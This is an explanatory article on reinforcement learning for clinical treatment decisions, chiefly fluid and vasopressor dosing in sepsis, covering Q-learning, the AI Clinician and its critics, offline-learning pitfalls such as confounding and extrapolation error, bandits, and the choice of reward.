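# Reinforcement learning from patient recovery in clinical AI, and the difficulty of explaining the learned policy

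## What does it mean to train a clinical system on patient recovery?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns to make a series of decisions that raise a numerical score, the *reward*. In medicine, the decisions are treatments, and the reward is based on patient outcomes, such as whether patients survive, come off a ventilator or report less pain. Training shifts the program's recommendations towards treatments that tended to be followed by good outcomes, without labels showing which treatment was correct on a given day. Researchers have tried this for HIV drugs, epilepsy, mechanical ventilation and insulin dosing, but the best-documented case is sepsis in intensive care.

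### One patient, a decision every four hours

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. For example, a 68-year-old woman might arrive in intensive care with pneumonia and falling blood pressure. Her doctors start antibiotics. Over the next few days, they must repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid to give her and how much *vasopressor*, a drug such as norepinephrine that raises blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels.

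*Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional approach as aiming for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, giving fluid until it stops helping, and adding vasopressors if the patient is still in shock. The article adds that a single pressure target probably does not suit everyone, and that doctors still disagree about how to balance the two treatments. Surplus fluid collects in the tissues and can damage organs later, and too much vasopressor can also cause long-term harm. More than 40% of patients who reach septic shock die in hospital.

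Doctors grade a patient's organ failure with the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment). It gives 0 to 4 points for each of the six items listed in *Back to Basics*: breathing, blood clotting, liver, kidneys, circulation and level of consciousness. A higher total means a sicker patient. A rise of at least 2 points together with a suspected or documented infection counts as sepsis. Septic shock also requires vasopressors and a blood lactate above 2 mmol/L, according to the criteria that *Sepsis-3 criteria in AmsterdamUMCdb* implements in code. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) updated the thresholds for the first time in 30 years, but the sepsis systems of 2017 to 2021 use the older version.

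To apply reinforcement learning to a patient's care, researchers must first define the problem precisely. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) does this for 19,275 sepsis patients, dividing each stay into four-hour steps.

The *state* is the summary of the patient's condition that the system receives when it chooses a treatment. Here it draws on 47 items, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. Deciding what to include and what to leave out takes medical judgment. For a patient already on a vasopressor, for example, the last dose may be enough, or the system may need the total since admission. The algorithms work only if the state holds everything relevant from the patient's history.

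An *action* is a treatment choice. Gottesman and colleagues sorted doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, one for no dose and four for the quarters of the range that doctors had prescribed. This gives 25 possible actions at every step and 15,625 possible courses of treatment over three steps, or half a day. The system does not control antibiotics or any other treatment.

The *policy* is the rule that training produces. It maps a state to an action, in this case a patient's condition to an amount of each treatment. Doctors also have a policy in the sense that their records show a pattern of choices, which the literature calls the *clinician policy*.

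The *reward* in this set-up is zero at every step except the last. Then it is positive if the patient lived and negative if she died, commonly +100 and −100. The *return* is the total reward over her whole course, with later rewards usually counted a little less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, then

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95 and a reward of +100 that arrives 13 steps away, the return is 100 × 0.95¹³, or about 51. With γ at 0.99 it is about 88. A discount factor close to 1 therefore makes a distant outcome weigh nearly as much as an immediate one.

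Nobody knows the woman's return while she is still being treated, but a system can estimate the average return for patients like her, called the *value*. The *Q-value* of a treatment is the expected return if she receives that treatment now and the policy chooses all the later ones. Gottesman and colleagues give a rough estimate of the value the doctors in their records achieved. With γ at 0.95 and 13 steps, each survivor contributes about +51 and each death about −51. Since 21% of the patients died, the average is 0.79 × 51 − 0.21 × 51, or about 30. Training searches for a policy with a higher value than the doctors achieved.

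### Predicting, imitating, or rewarding the outcome

The same hospital records can train three quite different kinds of system.

A predictive model takes the woman's measurements and returns a risk, say a 35% chance of death. Most medical AI so far has been of this kind, and much of it is useful. But *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine*, a journal editorial, complains that doctors learn the patient may die without learning what to do about it. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prediction*, also distinguish "what will happen" from "what should be done", and regard reinforcement learning as the way to get from the first to the second. They are enthusiastic about the method, but warn that a policy that beats current practice on old records may be an elaborate copy of flawed care.

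An imitating model gives advice by treating each dose in the records as the right answer and learning to reproduce it, which engineers call behavioural cloning. At best, it consistently does what doctors already do, which might be useful in a hospital short of specialists. But the medical literature has no settled standard of good sepsis treatment for a model to copy, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) gives this as the reason for preferring a reward.

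A system that learns from reward needs no such standard. Suppose most patients in a similar state received a large volume of fluid, while a minority received less fluid and an earlier vasopressor, and survived more often. A system that imitates doctors will recommend the large volume because that is what they mostly gave, while a reward-trained policy will recommend the minority's treatment. Of the three kinds of system, only this one can recommend something doctors did not usually do. That ability is the whole appeal of the method, but it is also the source of most of the danger, because the minority may have survived for a reason other than their treatment.

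The OVISS study provides an example of such a departure. It concerned vasopressin, a second drug that doctors add when norepinephrine alone does not keep blood pressure high enough. In practice, doctors started it when norepinephrine had reached a median of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the learned policy favoured starting at about 0.20, below the 0.25 to 0.50 that guidelines suggest. Some earlier trial data are consistent with this policy. But *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians reading such studies, urges caution because the estimated gain in survival was larger than one would expect. Pooled randomised trials of this class of drug give a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04, which includes no effect.

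Designers often limit how far a system can depart from usual practice. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defended their sepsis system, the AI Clinician, in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They stressed that it could choose only among treatments that doctors had given fairly often. In 513 of its 750 patient states, more than 5% of the patients in the training records had received the treatment it recommended. Five per cent is a low threshold, but it keeps the system away from treatments that the records contain no data on.

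### Learning from records and learning from new patients

In textbook reinforcement learning, a program tries an action, receives a reward and adjusts its behavior, perhaps millions of times. This is called *online* learning, and for a game or a simulated robot it takes only computing time. In intensive care, it would mean giving septic patients untested doses to see whether they survive. Gottesman and colleagues rule that out unless there is already evidence that the new strategy may be better than current care. Learning would also be slow, because a reward for 90-day survival takes three months to arrive.

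Sepsis researchers therefore use *offline* reinforcement learning, which builds a policy from stored records without trying anything on new patients. This means the program can't test its estimates of how well treatments work. If the records contain no similarly sick patient who received a particular dose, the estimated value of that dose is a guess. Researchers must also judge the finished policy indirectly, through *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how it would perform using records of patients whom doctors treated under a different policy.

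Most of those records come from MIMIC (the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), an anonymised database that researchers anywhere can apply to use. Its third version, MIMIC-III, covers 61,532 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012, and includes vital signs, laboratory tests, drugs and deaths. By March 2019, according to Komorowski and colleagues, well over a dozen preprints had used the sepsis dataset they had extracted from it. Researchers now also use a newer version, MIMIC-IV. *Timing of vasopressin initiation and mortality in patients with septic shock* (Xu, Cai and Zheng, 2023), for example, used both versions. This openness has made results easy to compare, but it also means that much of what the field knows about learned sepsis policies is based on how one hospital treated its patients more than a decade ago.

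Online learning is realistic where a wrong choice does little harm and the response comes quickly. A phone programme that coaches people to walk more, or reminds them to take their tablets, can send a message in the morning and have the result by evening, and a badly timed message is only an annoyance. The programme can vary its messages partly at random, record how people respond, and change its policy while it runs. Digital health researchers call these programmes just-in-time adaptive interventions, and *Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes them and the treatment of long-term illness as two natural uses of reinforcement learning.

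### Why sicker patients make treatment look harmful

Random variation in treatment matters because the records are misleading without it. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients may make it look as if treatment kills. This is called *confounding*, where a third factor, here the severity of illness, affects both the treatment and the outcome and so distorts the apparent link between them.

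A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a drug helps two groups of patients, 100 who are severely ill and 100 with milder illness.

| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 32 of 80 die (40%) | 10 of 20 die (50%) |
| Milder cases | 1 of 20 dies (5%) | 8 of 80 die (10%) |
| All patients | 33 of 100 die (33%) | 18 of 100 die (18%) |

The high dose saves lives within each group, but across all patients it seems to nearly double the death rate, because most of those who got it were severely ill to begin with. If a system's state included severity, it could separate the two groups and reach the right answer. Otherwise, it would learn from the bottom row and withhold the drug.

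The remedy is to record whatever influenced the doctors and include it in the state, but no statistical test can confirm that nothing has been left out. A doctor may have noticed that the woman looked grey, or heard from her family that she was declining before she came in, and either fact could be missing from the database. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that only people who know the disease can judge whether something important is missing.

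The usual adjustment for severity works for a single decision but can fail for a sequence of them, because a patient's condition is both a result of earlier treatment and a cause of later treatment. For example, the fluid a patient receives at noon changes her blood pressure at four o'clock, and her doctors use that pressure to choose the next dose.

### Dynamic treatment regimes

Statisticians were working on this problem long before the sepsis systems appeared. In 1986 James Robins published a method for estimating the effect of exposures that continue over time, and applied it to workplace deaths. That line of work led to the *dynamic treatment regime*, a set of rules for choosing the treatment at each stage of an illness based on the patient's history up to then. Susan Murphy's 2003 paper "Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes" addressed how to find the best set of rules from data. Computer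 scientists had meanwhile approached a similar problem in a different way. Christopher Watkins's 1989 thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, introduced Q-learning, the method that gave the Q-value its name.

A dynamic treatment regime is, for practical purposes, a policy. The two terms differ more in how researchers have used them than in their mathematics. Statisticians typically studied chronic illness with a handful of decision points, such as what to prescribe for depression when the first drug has failed. *Medical Knowledge Integration into Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2024) still frames the subject in terms of stages of chronic disease. Statisticians also designed trials that randomize patients again at each stage, so that severity doesn't determine who gets which treatment and confound the results. The sepsis work pursued the same goal with dozens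 of measurements and a decision every four hours, but mostly without such trials.

### What has counted as recovery

Studies have defined "recovery" in different ways. The simplest definition is survival. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a sepsis study in which Komorowski and colleagues set the reward at +100 if a patient was alive 90 days after the onset of sepsis and −100 if the patient had died. They chose 90-day survival because, in their words, "this is what matters to patients". Other systems reward survival to hospital discharge. These are *outcome rewards*, which depend only on the final result. They are hard to dispute but crude, since a patient who is alive on day 90 earns the full +100 even if she cannot climb her own stairs.

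A *proxy reward* is instead based on something easier to measure that is supposed to indicate recovery. Some sepsis studies reward a falling SOFA score. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) rewards the system whenever an index of the risk of death drops over a four-hour step. Blood pressure and coming off the ventilator are other candidates. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) classes coming off the ventilator as a short-term goal, in contrast to preventing permanent organ damage.

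Intensive-care trials often use an intermediate measure called organ-support-free days, which counts the days within a fixed period, such as four weeks, that a patient spends alive and without a ventilator, vasopressors or other treatment to support failing organs. Death usually receives the lowest score.

Outside intensive care, the definition of recovery depends on the disease. In *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment*, the goal is to eradicate the stomach bacterium, and a test can confirm this after the course of drugs. Chronic pain is rarely fatal and no test shows that it has gone, so the available measures are symptom scores, in which patients rate their own pain, and function, such as whether they can again work a full day or sleep through the night.

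## How does an outcome weeks later shape today's treatment choice?

Clinicians may make a dozen or more treatment decisions for a patient with sepsis in her first three days of intensive care. If the reward is for survival at 90 days, each decision receives a reward of zero at the time, and her record doesn't show which dose helped. She may receive too much fluid on Monday and recover anyway, and the +100 reward for her survival will then count in favour of the fluid along with every other treatment. Reinforcement learning addresses this by averaging over many patients and working backwards. It estimates how patients fare from each condition they might reach late in the illness, and uses those estimates to judge the earlier treatments that lead to those conditions.

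### Fluids or a vasopressor

Suppose a patient has low blood pressure, her doctors can give either fluids or a vasopressor, and each treatment can lead to one of two conditions four hours later.

| Treatment now | Condition four hours later | Chance | Survival from there | Value of that condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids | Stable | 70% | 95% | 90 |
| Fluids | Fluid overload | 30% | 60% | 20 |
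| Vasopressor | Stable | 60% | 95% | 90 |
| Vasopressor | Pressure still low | 40% | 80% | 60 |

The last column uses a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, with no discounting. A stable patient has a 95% chance of surviving, so her condition is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100, or 90. The values of the two treatments follow from the values of the conditions they lead to:

fluids = 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69

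vasopressor = 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78

A system rewarded for stabilising patients within four hours would recommend fluids, while one rewarded for survival recommends the vasopressor. The vasopressor stabilises fewer patients right away but does less damage when it fails, so 89% of patients survive with it, compared with 84.5% with fluids. Komorowski and colleagues think real doctors often get this trade-off wrong. In their 2019 defence of the AI Clinician, they describe doctors giving extra fluid to improve blood pressure and urine output, which may harm the organs later.

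The ranking depends on numbers that a real system would have to estimate. If survival among patients whose pressure stayed low were below about 69% instead of 80%, fluids would rank first.

### The Bellman equation and Q-learning

The same calculation works at every step of an illness, and its general form is the *Bellman equation*. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on learning from stored data, give the version for the best possible policy:

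Q\*(s, a) = r + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q\*(s′, a′)

Here s is the patient's current state, a is the treatment under consideration, r is the immediate reward, and γ is the discount factor. Each s′ is a possible next state, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that she reaches it after receiving treatment a. The sum Σ runs over all possible next states. In each of them, a′ is a treatment the doctors could then choose, and max takes the highest Q-value among those treatments. The star marks values that assume the best choice at every later step.

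A treatment's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the patient's next state, assuming the patient gets the best available treatment from then on. In the example, r was 0, γ was 1, and the figures 90, 20 and 60 took the place of the max term. To evaluate a fixed policy, such as the doctors' own, researchers replace the max term with the value of the treatment that policy would choose next.

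Using the equation directly requires the probabilities P. *Q-learning* does without them. It goes through the records one step at a time, and each step supplies a state, a treatment, a reward and the state that followed. After each one it adjusts a single estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

The arrow means "replace the old estimate with". The bracket contains the new evidence, which is the reward just received plus the current best estimate for the next state. The *learning rate* α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards that evidence.

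A single patient's record shows how the outcome changes the estimates for earlier treatments. She arrives with low blood pressure, receives a vasopressor, becomes stable, receives routine care and survives. Every estimate starts at 0, with α at 0.5 and γ at 1.

| Pass through the record | Q(low pressure, vasopressor) | Q(stable, routine care) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 50 |
| Second | 25 | 75 |
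| Third | 50 | 87.5 |

On the first pass, only the last decision gets credit. On the second, the vasopressor gains value because the state it led to now has a value. In a longer record, the +100 would need more passes to reach the first decision. Records of other patients who received the same treatments and died lower the same estimates. With a small α and many patients, the estimates settle close to an average.

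Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, state that the program must keep sampling every possible step for this process to reach the right answer. Hospital records never meet that condition, because no doctor gave certain doses to patients in certain states.

### How the AI Clinician worked

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) applied this reasoning to data from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III. For each patient, they took up to 72 hours of data, from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, and divided it into four-hour windows. Within each window, they averaged measurements such as heart rate and added up others such as urine output.

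Each window then held 48 variables, whose values could combine in far too many ways to tabulate. The team therefore sorted the windows into 750 patient states using *k-means clustering*, which groups records with similar measurements, and added two final states, death and discharge. Patients in the same state get the same recommendation. Fewer states would have lumped together patients who differ in important ways, while more than about 1,000 would have left too few patients in many of them.

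The actions were the usual 25 combinations of doses, and the reward was the ±100 for 90-day survival, with γ at 0.99.

Komorowski and colleagues then counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment, and converted the counts into the probabilities P. They dropped any transition that occurred fewer than five times, so the policy could not choose rare treatments. They also excluded patients whose doctors had apparently withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to prolong life and their choices were the wrong examples for the system to learn from.

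Counts that small can produce misleading estimates. In the invented example above, fluids stabilise 70% of patients and have a value of 69. If the records held only five patients who received fluids, there would be about a one in six chance that all five stabilised. If they did, the system would value fluids at 90 and recommend them over the vasopressor.

With the table of probabilities complete, the team ran *policy iteration*. It starts with a random policy and uses the Bellman equation to calculate the value of each state under that policy. It then switches each state to the treatment with the highest Q-value, recalculates, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Levine and colleagues explain that, with a table of this kind, each round improves the policy until it reaches the best one possible. That policy is the best for the table, which is only a model of how patients respond.

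Komorowski and colleagues later reported checking that model by simulating 2.5 million patient courses under the doctors' own policy. In the simulation, 22.47% of patients died, compared with 22.5% of the real patients. The model therefore reproduces the average death rate under the doctors' usual treatment, but this check can't show whether the model is right about treatments they seldom gave.

The team built 500 versions of the system from different random selections of the records, chose the one with the best score on patients held back from training, and tested it on a second database of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. That database had no 90-day follow-up, so they used death in hospital as the outcome instead.

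On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in the second database were on a vasopressor 17% of the time, and would have been on one 30% of the time under the learned policy. When the doctors' vasopressor dose differed from the recommended one, it was lower in 75% of cases. Among patients who received less than the recommended dose, the median shortfall was 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute. In effect, the system would have put many more patients on a vasopressor, mostly at small doses, including some patients who were not in shock.

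Komorowski and colleagues claimed that the treatments their system selected had, on average, a reliably higher value than the doctors' own, with an estimated score of 84.5 compared with 56.9 on the scale from −100 to +100. They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommendations, and that it rose as doses went further above or below them. Both findings come from patients whom doctors treated without the system. Other researchers soon disputed the scores and the claim that clinicians could interpret the recommendations.

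Some outside evidence supports the direction of the advice. In their reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues cite a 2019 randomised trial in which earlier norepinephrine controlled shock more often than standard care did. But control of shock is a short-term result, and the AI Clinician's claim concerned survival. In the same reply, they say that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

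### Why four hours?

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 earlier sepsis studies, nearly all of which followed the AI Clinician in using a four-hour window. Komorowski and colleagues had themselves called the window coarse, a compromise between having enough data in each window and catching sudden changes. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within four hours, and the record of that window will show only an average.

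Sun and Tang trained policies on the same patients with time steps of one, two, four and eight hours. In one of their two training set-ups, the one- and two-hour policies gave the best and most stable results overall, but the pattern was different in the other. The comparison shows that the four-hour step is a convention, though it doesn't settle which step is right.

Shorter steps also have a drawback, since the value of the outcome must be passed back through more of them. The discount factor, γ, applies per step, not per hour. With γ at 0.99, a reward 72 hours away keeps 83% of its weight if the steps last four hours, but only 48% if they last one. A researcher who shortens the step without changing γ therefore also reduces the weight placed on survival.

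### Keeping the policy close to what doctors did

The max in the Bellman equation favors overestimated treatments, which is a problem when a system learns only from records. Suppose doctors never gave a particular high dose of vasopressor to patients in a certain state, and its true value there is 30. Most systems since the AI Clinician have used a neural network instead of a table of states, and the network estimates a value for that dose anyway by extrapolating from other doses and patients. An estimate of 10 does no harm because the max ignores low values, but if the estimate is 90, the max selects the dose and the policy recommends it. The Bellman equation then uses the 90 to calculate the value of every earlier treatment that leads to this state.

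The system therefore tends to choose the doses whose benefits it most overestimates, and because offline training never tests those doses on patients, no poor results come back to correct the estimates.

Fujimoto and colleagues, who call this *extrapolation error*, demonstrated it with a simulated hopping robot. They trained two programs simultaneously on the same data. One controlled the robot and so generated the data, while the other only learned from it. The second program did much worse in every trial. When they trained a program on a million steps of an expert's behaviour, it soon chose other actions over the expert's because it had wrongly estimated them to be better.

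A second difficulty is that one unusual treatment can put a patient in a condition that the records hardly cover, where the next recommendation is even less reliable. Levine and colleagues give a worst-case result for a program that copies a perfect expert and errs in a small fraction of familiar situations. If the program is trained only on records, its expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps. If it can also collect new examples of the situations its own choices lead to, labeled with the right answers, the growth is only proportional to the number of steps. Over 18 steps, with an error rate of 1%, the two limits are about 3.2 and 0.18 mistakes, ignoring a constant factor that appears in both.

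The AI Clinician handled unfamiliar treatments by deleting rare transitions from its table. Systems that use neural networks need a different method, and two are common.

*Batch-constrained Q-learning* excludes treatments that doctors rarely chose. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) describes the version for a fixed set of actions. A model estimates how likely doctors were to give each treatment in the patient's state. The program divides each probability by that of the most likely treatment and discards any treatment whose ratio falls below a threshold τ. It then recommends the remaining treatment with the highest Q-value. During training, it applies the same restriction when it takes the maximum Q-value over possible next treatments.

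Suppose that in some state doctors gave a little fluid to 50% of patients, more fluid to 30%, a low dose of vasopressor to 15% and a high dose to 5%. With τ at 0.2, the cut-off is 10%, which excludes only the high dose. With τ at 0.5, the cut-off is 25%, which also excludes the low dose, however good its results were. Setting τ to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and setting it to 1 gives a system that imitates doctors.

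*Conservative Q-learning* leaves every treatment on the menu but marks down the ones that lack support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce. For each step in the records, the quantity is

w × [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, d)] + ½ × [Q(s, d) − target]²

where d is the dose the doctor gave, the sum runs over all the doses on the menu, and the target is the bracket from the Q-learning update. The second part is the ordinary learning error. The first part is the penalty, with a weight w that the researcher sets.

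The expression log Σ exp Q is a smooth version of the maximum. If the Q-values are 50 for the doctor's dose, 45 for another and 90 for one that nobody tried, the expression is about 90 and the bracket about 40. Training can shrink the penalty by lowering the 90, which no results support. Lowering it to 50 brings the bracket below 1. A dose that doctors did use, with good results, keeps a high value because lowering it would increase the learning error in the second part.

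Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough w, the estimated value of the learned policy is very probably no higher than its true value. This guarantee covers the policy as a whole, so the estimate for an individual treatment can still be too high. The guarantee also assumes that the state contains everything relevant. Neither method corrects for confounding, which can distort the estimated value of a very common treatment as easily as that of a rare one.

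A policy can also stay too close to recorded practice. Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, trained a batch-constrained policy on 19,287 sepsis patients with τ at 0.5. Its recommendations matched the doctors' choices about 62% of the time, but it almost never recommended more than 500 ml of fluid in a four-hour window. Doctors do give critically ill patients such volumes, in line with guidelines. Tang and colleagues suspect that these patients were too few and too varied for the program to learn the effects of larger volumes.

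To fix this, they estimated one value for the fluid dose and another for the vasopressor dose, then added the two. The program can then learn about large fluid volumes from every patient who received one, whatever their vasopressor dose. The revised policy recommended larger volumes more often. Adding the values assumes that the two treatments don't work against each other, which is reasonable for fluids and vasopressors but false for some pairs of drugs.

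The choice between copying doctors and trusting the estimates is still open. Batch-constrained learning remains a standard method, and *medR* (2026) uses it for both sepsis and ventilation. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a language model trained on doctors' decisions proposes a few plausible doses, and a separate program picks the one with the highest estimated long-term value. Every such design has a setting that limits how far the policy may stray from the doctors, and the records alone can't show what it should be.

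### Learning from each new response

A system that learns while it treats people can correct its mistakes if the result of each choice arrives soon. The simplest such system is a *bandit*, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler with several machines has to find out which one pays best while playing them. A *contextual bandit* also uses information about the person, and *A Deep Bayesian Bandits Approach for Anticancer Therapy* (2022) gives symptoms and laboratory results as examples of this context.

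It is hard to decide how often the system should try the treatment that currently looks worse. If it never does, an unlucky start could permanently rule out a good treatment. *Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, is one answer. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) calls it the earliest rule for shifting patients towards the better arm of a trial as results come in.

*A Contextual-bandit-based Approach for Informed Decision-making in Clinical Trials* (2018) describes a system that keeps a tally of successes and failures for each treatment. From each tally, the system derives a probability curve for the treatment's true success rate, which narrows as results accumulate. For the next patient, it draws one number at random from each curve and gives the treatment with the highest draw. It then observes the response, updates the tally and repeats the process.

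Suppose a programme has two messages that remind people to take their tablets. Message A has worked for 3 people out of 10, and message B for 5 out of 10. If the system began with no preference, the next person has about an 81% chance of getting B. If B works for that person, the chance rises to about 86% for the one after, and if it fails, the chance drops to 75%. The system still tries message A regularly, so A's chance of being chosen would rise again if its poor start had been bad luck.

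Designers can slow the shift by raising these probabilities to a power below 1 and rescaling them to add up to 100%. With a power of one half, the 81% becomes 67%, and more people receive the message that currently looks worse.

To take context into account, the 2018 paper runs a separate bandit for each type of patient. This can leave little data for each type, since just ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 types. *IntelligentPooling* (2020), a method for health apps, applies some of what it learns from one user to the others. Oralytics, an oral-health programme described in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024), goes further and combines the data from all its participants. It makes two decisions a day for each person over 70 days but updates its estimates only once a week, on Sunday mornings, whereas the textbook version updates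 after every response.

A plain bandit also has no Bellman equation. It evaluates each choice by the response that follows and ignores how that choice affects the person's condition at the next decision. If the reward were stability four hours later, it would learn to give fluids to the patient with low blood pressure. Oralytics kept the bandit but adjusted its reward so that it approximates a system that looks ahead.

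## Which measure of recovery should be rewarded?

A reinforcement learning system learns to maximize its reward, even a badly chosen one, so researchers have to decide how to represent recovery as a number. The main options differ in what they measure and leave out, and in how soon the system receives the result.

| Reward | What the system learns about a patient | When | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
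| Survival | Whether she was alive at discharge or on day 90 | Once, at the end | Which treatment helped, and how well she recovered |
| Physiological target | Whether a measurement such as blood pressure is in range | Every step | Whether reaching the target did her any good |
| Composite score | Whether several organs are improving, often with survival added | Every step | Anything outside the score, such as strength or memory |
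| Patient-reported outcome | How much pain she feels, or what she can do again | When she answers, from minutes to months later | How patients are doing if they can't or don't answer |
| Reward inferred from doctors' choices | Which treatments doctors seemed to favour | Every step | Whether the doctors were right |
| Reward learned from clinical notes | How well the stay went, as doctors described it | Every step, though doctors write the summary at the end | What nobody wrote down, and life after discharge |

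Patient-reported outcomes suit chronic pain but are of little use for a sedated patient on a ventilator. The sepsis and surgery experiments below rely entirely on hospital records.

Composite scores for sepsis usually build on SOFA, the organ-failure score. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) uses SOFA as the reward and sets a separate safety limit of around 8 mmol/L on blood lactate, a sign of poor circulation. Because SOFA moves in whole points, real progress can go unrewarded. A patient whose bilirubin, a marker of liver function, falls from 5.8 to 2.1 mg/dL still scores 2 points for her liver. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the steps with smooth curves so that the reward responds to such changes.

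SOFA also counts some treatments as signs of illness. In the older version, low blood pressure alone scores 1 point, and any dose of norepinephrine scores at least 3. A reward based on the full score therefore penalises the system for starting the drug, at least until the patient improves.

Researchers can also infer a reward from doctors' decisions instead of writing a formula. *State of the Art of Machine Learning–Enabled Clinical Decision Support* describes this method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, as finding the most reasonable reward function from examples of those decisions. Its weakness, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, is that it assumes the decisions were already optimal. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) used the method to build a reward that also includes the main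 factors behind mortality and indicators from treatment guidelines.

### Blood pressure now or survival later

The sharpest dispute about rewards followed the publication of the AI Clinician. Jeter, Josef and colleagues built a version of the system using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They described one patient whose blood pressure was below the recommended 65 mmHg for much of 15 hours while their version recommended no treatment.

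Jeter and colleagues blamed several parts of the design, including the reward. They argued that a system rewarded only for long-term survival can't learn the crucial link between doses and blood pressure, and may adopt harmful practices such as giving vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure is normal. They wanted the reward to reflect both short-term and long-term goals, because doctors pursue the two together.

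Komorowski and colleagues replied that the rebuilt system differed from theirs and that one patient's case was weak evidence. The patient's doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours, which suggested unusual circumstances. They also defended the reward, citing trials of blood pressure, urine output and oxygen levels as evidence that improving short-term measurements can reduce survival.

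The oxygen evidence is strong. In the ARDSNet ventilation trial of 2000, patients who received larger breaths had better oxygen levels at first but died more often. The blood-pressure evidence is weaker, since Komorowski and colleagues themselves say that randomised trials found no difference in mortality between pressure targets. Those trials also compared one target with another and didn't test leaving very low pressure untreated, which worried Jeter and colleagues.

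*medR* (2026), in which a language model writes the reward, gives a different argument against rewarding survival. It accepts survival as the ultimate measure of success but considers it too noisy to learn from, because a robust patient may survive poor care and a very sick one may die despite excellent care.

A rough calculation supports them. In the earlier example, 89% of patients survived with a vasopressor and 84.5% with fluids. A trial would need about 900 patients on each treatment to detect that difference reliably. The AI Clinician's records contained an average of roughly 330 four-hour windows per patient state, spread across 25 possible treatments. The Bellman equation helps by pooling evidence from later states, but many estimates still rest on few patients.

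*medR* also rejects 90-day survival because much of what happens after intensive care is outside the system's control. If a patient dies 60 days after discharge, the system might wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging her was a mistake. But a reward that stops at discharge doesn't account for harm from sending patients home too early.

### Adding earlier rewards without changing the goal

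*Reward shaping* means adding extra rewards along the way to speed up learning. One form of it, *potential-based shaping*, offers a partial way out of the dispute. Researchers first choose a *potential* Φ(s), a number for how promising each state looks. At every step, they then add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

with the same symbols as in the Bellman equation. *medR* credits Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell with proving in 1999 that this addition doesn't change which policy is best.

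The proof depends on cancellation. Over three steps, the added rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel. If researchers set the potential to zero once the stay has ended, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the patient's starting state. The total reward for every treatment available in that state shifts by the same amount, so the treatments' ranking stays the same.

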